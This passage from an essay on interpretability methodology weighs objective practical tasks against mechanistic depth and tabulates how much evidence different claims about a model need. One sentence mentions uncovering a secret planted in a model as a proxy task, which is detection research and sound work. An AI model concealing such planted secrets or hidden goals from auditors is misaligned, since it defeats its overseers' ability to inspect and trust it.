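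The argument is that people are easily persuaded that they have understood a network, and a task with an objective score can show them that they have not. Such a task also forces researchers to compare their method with ones that don't use interpretability, a comparison that studies of circuits often omit. For instance, in English, reliance on the digit circuit predicted arithmetic errors slightly less well than the model's uncertainty about its next token did.

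Success on a practical task is weak evidence about a mechanism, as is successful steering. Results on a proxy task may also fail to generalize, because a method that uncovers a secret planted in a model may not uncover one that arose in ordinary training. Researchers who judge work by its usefulness still need to vary the task, the model and the prompts.

### How much evidence each kind of claim needs

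These positions conflict less when applied to different kinds of claims. Depth matters most for claims about how a model does a task, and practical tests matter most for claims about deployment. Neither kind of claim depends on the other. An engineer can show that a filter works on real traffic without knowing the mechanism behind it, and a researcher can fully explain a mechanism without learning anything useful to the engineer.

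The last column gives a reasonable minimum, drawn from the arguments above and from the ways in which earlier findings failed to transfer.

| Claim | What it says | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This component matters here | Changing it changes the answer, in this model and on prompts like these | An intervention on matched prompts; a control of similar size elsewhere in the model; results for separate groups of prompts as well as the average |
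| This is how the task is done | The model follows certain steps to reach its answer | All of the above; a stated algorithm whose predictions differ from those of a rival; interventions on the intermediate steps; several versions of the task, including hard ones and ones the model gets wrong |
| This is a general faculty of the model | The same mechanism, such as a sense of confidence, serves many tasks | Evidence that the label fits better than its alternatives; the same intervention, unchanged, having the predicted effect on several dissimilar tasks; an unrelated task on which it has no effect |
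| This will work in deployment | A method will have the intended effect when people use the system | A test on the deployed model with a fresh sample of real or realistic use; a comparison with simpler methods; a check for harm to other behaviour; a new test whenever the model or its use changes substantially |
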